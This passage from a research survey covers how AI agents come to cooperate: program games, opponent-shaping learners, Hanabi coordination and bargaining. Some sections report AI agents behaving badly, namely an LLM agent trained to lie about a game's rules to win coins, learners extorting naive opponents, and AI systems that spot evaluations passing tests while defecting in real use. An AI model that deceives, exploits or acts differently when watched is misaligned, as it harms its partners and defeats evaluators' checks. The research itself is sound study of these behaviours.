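Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had DeepSeek-V3 write programs that judge the similarity of the opponent's code. The model wrote the two players' programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Over ten such matches, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 out of 306 cases. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the analysis was inconclusive, which could produce much the same result without any judgement of similarity.

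### When the opponent can't see a change

An agent may also know which company made another agent, or be able to ask it questions, without seeing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency covers all these cases. Ann's program receives a belief about Bob's code rather than the code itself. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs he might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces. If the map identifies every program with certainty, the players are in the program game of the previous section. If it produces the same belief for every program, they are in the ordinary game.

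Duclaux and colleagues proved that the game can also reduce to the ordinary game when the map reveals a good deal. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit and every action the player could take, another program takes that action and produces the same belief in the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game.

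Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Ann can replace her program with one that looks the same to Bob's program but defects. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Ann gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium. Knowing who made Ann's program or what language it is written in doesn't help Bob if a program that defects could share both.

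Testing has the same weakness, because if Bob knows only how Ann's program responded to a set of test inputs, she can submit one that passes every test and defects on other inputs. Tests can deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from real use. Oesterheld's simulating program meets this condition because the simulated program receives the same input as it would in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that can recognise when they are being evaluated may not meet it.

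Duclaux and colleagues gave programs varying amounts of information about each other, using the eight programs and the payoffs from their earlier simulations. The information came from comparing either how the programs behave or the structure of their code. They measured transparency from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least $\alpha$ to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were, so a higher $\alpha$ means more caution.

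Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution ($\alpha$) | Information about | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
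| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

Below these thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, though some cycled without settling. The results assume that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the programs' limits. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

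The thresholds probably make cooperation look easier than it would be among strangers, because each player could choose only from eight programs. A designer who can write any program could copy a cooperative one and change a few characters to make it defect. The two programs would look nearly identical in a comparison of code, so the threshold of 0.07 is particularly doubtful. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether outcomes that can be sustained with less transparency can always be sustained with more, since programs that receive different information may behave differently.

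## Learning agents that account for each other's learning

Agents that cannot inspect each other's programs can still learn from repeated play. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, observes the rewards and gradually changes its strategy to earn more. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, a basic reinforcement learner has no beliefs about the other player's strategy. Such an independent learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the world, even though that player is learning too. In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found that two independent learners end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

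### Why independent learners stop cooperating

With the payoffs used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose Bob cooperates in a fraction $b$ of rounds. Ann defects after he defects, and repays his cooperation by cooperating in the next round with probability $r$. Over a long game their average payoffs are

$$V_A = 1 + 2b - rb, \qquad V_B = 1 + 2rb - b.$$

Each time Bob cooperates, he gives up 1 and gets back $2r$ on average, so he learns to cooperate more if $r$ is above one half. Ann therefore has a good reason to keep $r$ high. But if she treats $b$ as fixed, returning his cooperation only lowers her payoff, so her learning pushes $r$ down. Once $r$ falls below one half, Bob's learning pushes $b$ down too, until both defect and each gets 1.

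Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, observed this outcome with strategies made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 per round (converted to the payoffs used here).

### Looking one step ahead

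Foerster and colleagues' rule, known as LOLA, has Ann maximise the payoff she will get after Bob's next learning step, taking into account that she can influence that step. She assumes that Bob is an independent learner, who will change $b$ by $\eta\, \partial V_B/\partial b$, where $\eta$ is his learning rate. She then changes $r$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial r} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_B}{\partial r\,\partial b}.$$

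The first term is what an independent learner would use. In the second, $\partial V_A/\partial b$ is how much Ann gains if Bob cooperates more, and $\partial^2 V_B/\partial r\,\partial b$ is how much a higher $r$ strengthens his incentive to do so. In this example the whole expression is

$$-b + 2\eta(2-r).$$

If $b$ and $r$ are both one half, it is positive when $\eta$ is above one sixth, so Ann starts repaying Bob more often if he learns quickly enough. Real strategies contain many numbers, so the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the terms mean the same thing.

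Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round, close to the 2 for full cooperation, and mostly learned to play tit for tat. Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules with each other:

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Independent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | Independent | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
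| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 |

A player gains by switching from independent learning to LOLA, whether the other player learns independently or uses LOLA. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other player uses LOLA, does worse against LOLA than LOLA does against itself. These results cover only rules that adjust a strategy in small steps. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

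"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player earns a point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their colour. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's strategies from behaviour instead of reading the exact parameters.

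### Two agents that each think the other is naive

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other's learning without having to adapt to the other's influence. In some simple games, LOLA agents move away from stable outcomes where ordinary learning would settle, and earlier researchers had suspected that the wrong assumption caused this.

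One remedy is to use second-order LOLA, then third-order and so on, like the levels in a level-k model. Willi and colleagues proved that if this sequence converges, each agent has a correct model of the other's learning, but that in some games it never converges. Their method, COLA, trains neural networks to find a pair of learning steps that are each correct given the other. It works over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA, but they also proved that agents with correct models can still move away from stable outcomes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA did not find tit for tat, although its agents' total payoff was close to the maximum. LOLA's agents therefore did not need accurate models of each other to learn tit for tat.

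LOLA is also limited in practice because it looks only one learning step ahead and requires the other agent's exact strategy or an estimate of it. Its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in an agent's strategy), so LOLA is impractical for language models with billions of parameters.

### Learning to shape over many episodes

An agent can discover from experience how another agent will learn, instead of calculating it. Chris Lu and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with M-FOS, which treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) developed the approach further.

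In each of the 20 episodes of their prisoner's dilemma experiments, a naive agent (an independent learner) plays 16 ten-round games in parallel and then updates its strategy. Its learning-aware opponent plays in all of these games but updates its own strategy only after the last episode. The learning-aware agent chooses each action with a neural network that can take in up to 200 rounds of history, which contain evidence of how the naive agent has been changing.

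The difficulty is working out how much credit each action deserves. If Ann cooperates in one game, she affects the rest of that game. She also changes about one sixteenth of the data that Bob will learn from, and his new strategy will then affect all 16 games. With $B$ parallel games, the rule therefore gives her action a credit of

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(G_{\text{now}} + \sum_{j=1}^{B} G_{\text{later}}^{(j)}\right),$$

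where $G_{\text{now}}$ is what she earns in the rest of the current game and $G_{\text{later}}^{(j)}$ is what she earns in later episodes of the $j$th parallel series. M-FOS leaves out the factor $1/B$ for the current game, which gives that game 16 times too much weight here. The immediate gain from defecting then hides the effect on Bob's learning.

In mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents trained with the new rule cooperated with each other, while those trained with M-FOS defected. The agents trained with the new rule were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had no access to its strategy or learning rule. Against naive agents, they defected little in the early episodes, then exploited the cooperation this had encouraged.

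Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game called CleanUp-lite, in which two agents on a small grid collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt, so at least one agent has to spend time cleaning it. Each agent can also zap the other, freezing it for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to zap less and do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. When learning-aware agents met each other, they zapped less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with those other methods.

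### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that make one player's long-run gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other's. For example, suppose that cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives the other player 2. Ann cooperates with probability 5/7 after Bob cooperates and always defects after he defects. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 point and gets back 10/7 on average, a net gain of 3/7. Ann receives 2 points and loses 5/7 on average, a net gain of 9/7. In the long run, her total gain is three times his however he plays.

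Bob's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives him an average of 1.43 and Ann 2.29. If Ann always returned his cooperation, she would be playing tit for tat, and both would get 2. An independent learner is easy to exploit because it moves towards whatever currently gives it more reward and never refuses to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Meulemans and colleagues found that the strategies their agents learned against naive opponents closely matched Press and Dyson's.

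Two players who both use Ann's strategy do badly. If both cooperate in the first round, each has only about a 3% chance of cooperating in the eleventh. But if they keep learning, each finds that the other reciprocates cooperation more than half the time, so each has a reason to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues trained two agents to extort naive learners and then let them play each other, and both became cooperative.

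When every agent tries to shape the others, the outcome depends on how they began. Meulemans and colleagues found that mutual defection persisted in groups that contained only learning-aware agents from the outset. These agents all keep their strategies fixed during the long sequences they learn from, so none of them gets evidence that rewarding cooperation can teach others to cooperate. Naive learners provide that evidence, which makes it worthwhile for learning-aware agents to switch from always defecting to extortion. The other learning-aware agents then make it worthwhile to switch from extortion to cooperation.

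In a mixed group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, and even agents that started out almost always defecting learned to cooperate. Tit for tat isn't an equilibrium either, because an agent can teach naive learners faster with a slightly different strategy. Agents that adopted such strategies still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate. Each agent models the other as a naive learner that takes a few learning steps from its current strategy. The modelled opponent can be shaped, but it still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the modelled opponent no longer resembled the real one. The agents then learned to extort and earned little when paired with each other.

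This makes cooperation depend on who else is learning. In the mixed prisoner's dilemma experiment, three quarters of the opponents were naive. The designer of a single agent usually can't choose that proportion, as the researchers could.

### Learning about an opponent within one game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do without a separate class of naive learners. A neural network that reads the whole history of a game can adapt to its opponent during the game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent can play both roles, since it learns quickly within each game, like a naive learner, and slowly across games, as its parameters change.

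The agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried.

The agents defected when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, because they then had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. They also defected when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but identified each opponent at the start. Information about opponents helped Duclaux and colleagues' programs to cooperate, but here it led to defection, because agents that didn't have to work out who they were facing didn't develop the adaptability that lets others shape their behaviour.

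Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They trained one agent only against fixed strategies and froze its parameters. A second agent, trained against the first, learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in this way, because they already learn in context and have been trained on many kinds of behaviour. Their experiments used small networks in a single two-player game, with a mix of opponents they had designed.

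### Rewarding whoever has treated you well

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a much simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than what that agent could expect on average in the same situation. Let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be the advantages to Ann and Bob of what happens in round $t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes Ann's action more likely in future if $A_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

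$$A_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k\right)B_t$$

instead, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum measures how well recent rounds have gone for Ann. If it is positive, the extra term makes her more likely to repeat actions that were good for Bob. If it is negative, the term makes her more likely to repeat actions that were bad for him. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced something close to tit for tat.

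The formula assumes that Bob chooses actions with higher rewards more often, as in quantal response. It avoids LOLA's computationally intensive second derivatives. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term takes a similar form under certain conditions. But during training, Ann's learning algorithm needs Bob's advantages as well as her own. A company that trains several agents together can provide these, but competing companies may not want to share them.

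Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength, because the method will not disturb a good equilibrium. But it also means that the method does not push agents away from mutual defection once they have settled there.

Most tests of opponent shaping involve two players, but Duque and colleagues also used a game with seven. The players collect apples, which grow back only if there are other apples nearby, so a greedy group soon runs out. In the evaluation, five copies of a trained agent played with two unfamiliar agents that took as many apples as they could. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and a greedy agent trained for a billion steps scores 1. The next best method scored 0.94.

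Cooperation therefore persisted with a larger group and some hostile, unfamiliar agents. However, the score comes from the best of ten training runs, and most of the group were copies of one agent.

### Language models that learn from each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether one language model can shape another through its moves alone. It uses two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One was a naive learner that updated after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of the outcomes.

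When both players were naive learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and got 1 each per round. A shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. This is worse for the victim than Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves a player who cooperates better off than under mutual defection. The opponent could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, but a learner that has almost stopped defecting gets little evidence that defecting would raise its score.

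The same method can help both players when their interests coincide. In a stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. Without a shaper, 90% of training runs ended with both players hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both hunted stags and the average payoff was 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not report what happens when two shapers meet.

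In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several language models against copies of themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models learned to play greedily in all three games tested, even though they had started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding earlier versions of a model as opponents did not prevent this.

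They then trained a small 2024 model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with Advantage Alignment. In one of the games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. If both claim everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5 per round. If they always leave the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50. For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents on their own rewards and cooperative agents on the sum of both players' rewards:

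| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents, but they took some advantage of cooperative ones.

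In a harder test, Piche and colleagues trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. The agent trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. New agents trained against the Advantage Alignment agents found no better strategy than cooperating.

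Training was less dependable, with two of eight runs ending in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed output. The average of 41.6 comes from agents playing copies of themselves, so it doesn't show how well two separately trained agents would cooperate.

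## Hanabi: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

Two agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate if they trained separately. Researchers often study this problem with the card game Hanabi, in which two to five players share a single score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in rank order, scoring one point per card and at most 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give one of a limited number of hints. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

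### Private conventions

Hints are scarce, so players do better if each hint conveys more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Any such code works if both players use it. Agents that train together in self-play come to share a code without having to explain it, but a separate training run can easily produce a different one.

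Zero-shot coordination means training agents to work with strangers from the first meeting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), agents trained with the leading method of the time averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and 2.52 with partners from other training runs (cross-play). One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

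### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a much simpler game. Ann and Bob, who have never met, each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. The levers have no labels that both players can refer to.

Matching on any lever is an equilibrium. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time, but a stranger can't tell which of the nine they chose. If Ann and Bob each pick one of the nine at random, they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd one out, they earn 0.9.

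Suppose Bob pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Ann should pull the 0.9 lever when

$$0.9q > \frac{1-q}{9}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{10}{91} \approx 0.11.$$

She therefore needs only an 11% chance that Bob has followed the same reasoning. The problem is purely one of equilibrium selection, because the players have no conflicting preferences among the equilibria.

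People often solve such problems with a focal point, an option that stands out because of what it means to them, such as a famous landmark where two friends might look for each other. In the lever game, the options have no such meaning, so players can only use the payoffs to choose between them.

### Training an agent to ignore labels

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, prepares an agent for a partner who labels things differently. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. If $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the expected score when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-Play maximises

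$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a symmetry drawn at random, which scrambles the second player's labels. If both strategies are to pull the third lever, scrambling sends the second player to each of the nine with equal probability, so the pair earns 1/9 even in training. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so the agents learn to pull that one.

In Hanabi, swapping colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every training game. An agent trained this way can't give "blue" a special meaning. Other-Play raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, it raised them from 17.65 to 22.07.

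Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Players kept the points they had earned if a game ended early. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

Shuffling the colour labels does not remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well whatever the colours are called.

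### Ties that remain

Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Two designers who supplied different symmetries could train incompatible agents.

Even with the same symmetries, agents may have a tie to break. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, Ann and Bob each pull a lever, and they earn 1 if they pull the same one and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, both repeating their choice and both switching would work equally well in the second round. If they don't match, neither would work, so they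 choose at random again.

Repeating after a match and switching after a match each earn 0.5 on average over the two rounds, so they score equally under Other-Play. But if Ann learns to repeat and Bob learns to switch, they fail to match in the second round whenever they match in the first, and they average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues' training runs produced both strategies.

In one proposed method, each designer trains several agents, ranks them with a shared tie-breaking rule and keeps the top one. This method has been proved optimal for the mathematical version of the problem. However, the rule can be arbitrary, and the experiments used a neural network with random parameters. Designers who share such a rule have agreed on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

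Treutlein and colleagues suggest allowing designers to share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues trained Other-Play agents in 11 variants that differed in such details. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from others. The small difference is encouraging, but one team built all the variants, so the experiment didn't test whether independent designers would interpret Other-Play in the same way.

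### Near-perfect scores between training runs

The large gap between self-play and cross-play scores in 2020 has since almost closed for agents trained by the same method. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with ordinary self-play but gave them a larger bonus for acting randomly (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). After training, each agent always took its most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, these agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. Agents trained with a smaller bonus scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play.

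Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same strategy, which treats symmetrical options alike without anyone having to list the symmetries. A small game shows that this strategy may still be a poor one. Ann sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If Bob guesses the pet, they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

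Ann and Bob could earn 10 points by using the light as a code, but strangers can't know whether "on" means cat or dog, so Ann should give up some points to show Bob the pet. If showing it lowers the score by 3, the method teaches Ann to do so and the pair earns 7. If it lowers the score by 8, showing the pet is still best and would earn 2. But during training, a Bob who acts very randomly often guesses wrong even after seeing the pet, so Ann learns to end the game for 1 point instead.

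### Partners who haven't prepared for strangers

Other-Play assumes that the stranger's designer also used Other-Play. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed a broader problem, ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates who may not have prepared for strangers. Such teammates can reverse the right choice in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the possible partners all come from self-play, each of them pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1. The best response is then to pick one of those nine at random, because the 0.9 lever would earn nothing.

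One approach to ad hoc teamwork is to infer a partner's type from its actions, much as Kalai and Lehrer's players learn each other's strategies. This assumes that Ann's list of types includes somebody like Bob (the grain-of-truth condition again) and that she has time to learn before mistakes do serious damage. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommended letting an agent first study ten recorded games played by its future teammates. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), Yang, Jeong and colleagues trained networks to infer both the habits and the location of a partner who is sometimes out of view. Their method had the highest average score among the methods compared in three test environments.

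A second approach is to train with many different partners, assuming that a new partner will resemble some of them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that this often falls short with new partners. Their method creates many virtual versions of the environment by blocking some of its states, which also exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues also reported that training across environments helps agents coordinate with strangers. Designers who vary the environment needn't foresee every kind of partner, but they must assume that what an agent learns about cooperating in one environment will carry over to another.

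### Playing with people

To cooperate with unfamiliar partners, competitive Hanabi players publish their conventions and teach them to newcomers (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026). In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues used more than 147,000 games from this community to build bots that stand in for human partners. The bots first learned to imitate the players, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Researchers in the challenge (AH2AC2) get only 3,079 of the games to learn from, and a team that loses all its lives scores 0.

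The two-player bots average 22.76 with each other. Other agents did worse with them:

| Method | Average score with the bots |
| --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of the 3,079 games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 |

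Off-belief learning used no human data. Its agents interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen at random, so at first they take hints only literally. Later stages of training build on this, like the levels in a level-k model. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied population, here 144 partners saved at different stages of 36 training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games.

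All the human games came from players who use the same family of conventions. An agent that scores well can therefore play well with this community, but may not play well with casual players like the board game club members.

### Language models that write the players

In late 2026 the best results came from combining self-play with written conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi, test it against itself and revise it. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt, and some runs also received the community's basic conventions in plain English. A hybrid method then trained a neural network through self-play, penalising it for departing from the program's moves.

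Chirra and colleagues paired the agents with the AH2AC2 bots and with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the same basic conventions:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
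| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows how little cross-play between training runs can reveal about other partners. Forkel and colleagues' agents coordinate almost perfectly with each other but fail badly with bots that follow human conventions. The hybrid did best with both kinds of bot. (Off-belief learning scored 19.70 in these tests instead of 21.04, so the scores in the two tables aren't directly comparable.)

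The programs also did well without any conventions to follow. In a version of Yokai where players may forget cards, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.9 and 6.5 in cross-play, compared with 5.7 for a small sample of human pairs. Programs by different companies' models also worked together. Because the models learned from similar text, they may have an advantage over two unrelated designers. But they weren't simply remembering solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard layouts in a cooperative cooking game, yet on all six its programs beat every earlier method the researchers compared in cross-play, and they still coordinated well on two new layouts.

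*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker coordination in nine small games, mostly with older models. In its version of the pet game, showing Bob the pet guarantees 5 points, but pairs of different models averaged far less. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant dog. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It mostly turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw, so the signal gave its partner no information.

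Meaningful labels can help models coordinate, but they also add competing focal points. In one lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others, while a different lever had a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short written principles, such as avoiding any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. This reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents choose the safe option in games where they had time to work out a convention together.

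Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger models and repeated testing, since Hayler and colleagues' models wrote each program in a single attempt. But stronger models don't always do better when they choose moves directly. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the pet far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Solving a maze together

Hanabi restricts communication, but agents that can talk freely may still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on 6×6 mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, with either a full map or two half-hidden maps that together showed everything. It then worked with a copy of itself, and each agent saw only one of the two maps. The pair could talk freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the shortest route that they completed, so 1 meant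 reaching the goal.

About half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. Splitting the information between two maps lowered scores for about a third of the models, while splitting the task between two agents lowered them for nearly all. Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, often had the largest drops.

In one failed conversation, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mistake wasn't immediately obvious. Swapping rows and columns is an arbitrary relabelling, like swapping colours in Hanabi, and the agents could have agreed on the order in one sentence at the start.

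OpenAI's o3 usually began with such a sentence, but the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did not. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second GPT-4.1 mini took over, which greatly improved the score. Bringing in o3 helped less the longer the two smaller models had been talking.

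## Dividing the gains: bargaining between agents that can commit

Hanabi players share one score, so they don't mind which convention they use as long as they all use the same one. Agents with separate interests also have to divide whatever they gain by cooperating, and each wants a larger share. In the demand game, Ann and Bob can split 10 points, and they simultaneously claim shares. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing.

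Any two claims that add up to exactly 10 are a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by claiming more or less. In whole numbers there are 11 such equilibria, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. Both players claiming all 10 is a twelfth equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing alone. There are also equilibria in which players choose their claims at random. For example, if each claims 4 with probability two thirds and otherwise claims 6, neither can do better by changing alone, but each averages only 4, and their claims total more than 10 one time in nine.

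Claiming 5 each is an obvious focal point when nothing distinguishes the players. But suppose the 10 points are the profit from a joint project, and Ann did 70% of the work. If she thinks shares should match work, she claims 7. If Bob thinks partners should split equally, he claims 5. Their claims total more than 10, so they get nothing, although each would have reached a deal with someone who shared their standard of fairness.

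### Two standards of fairness

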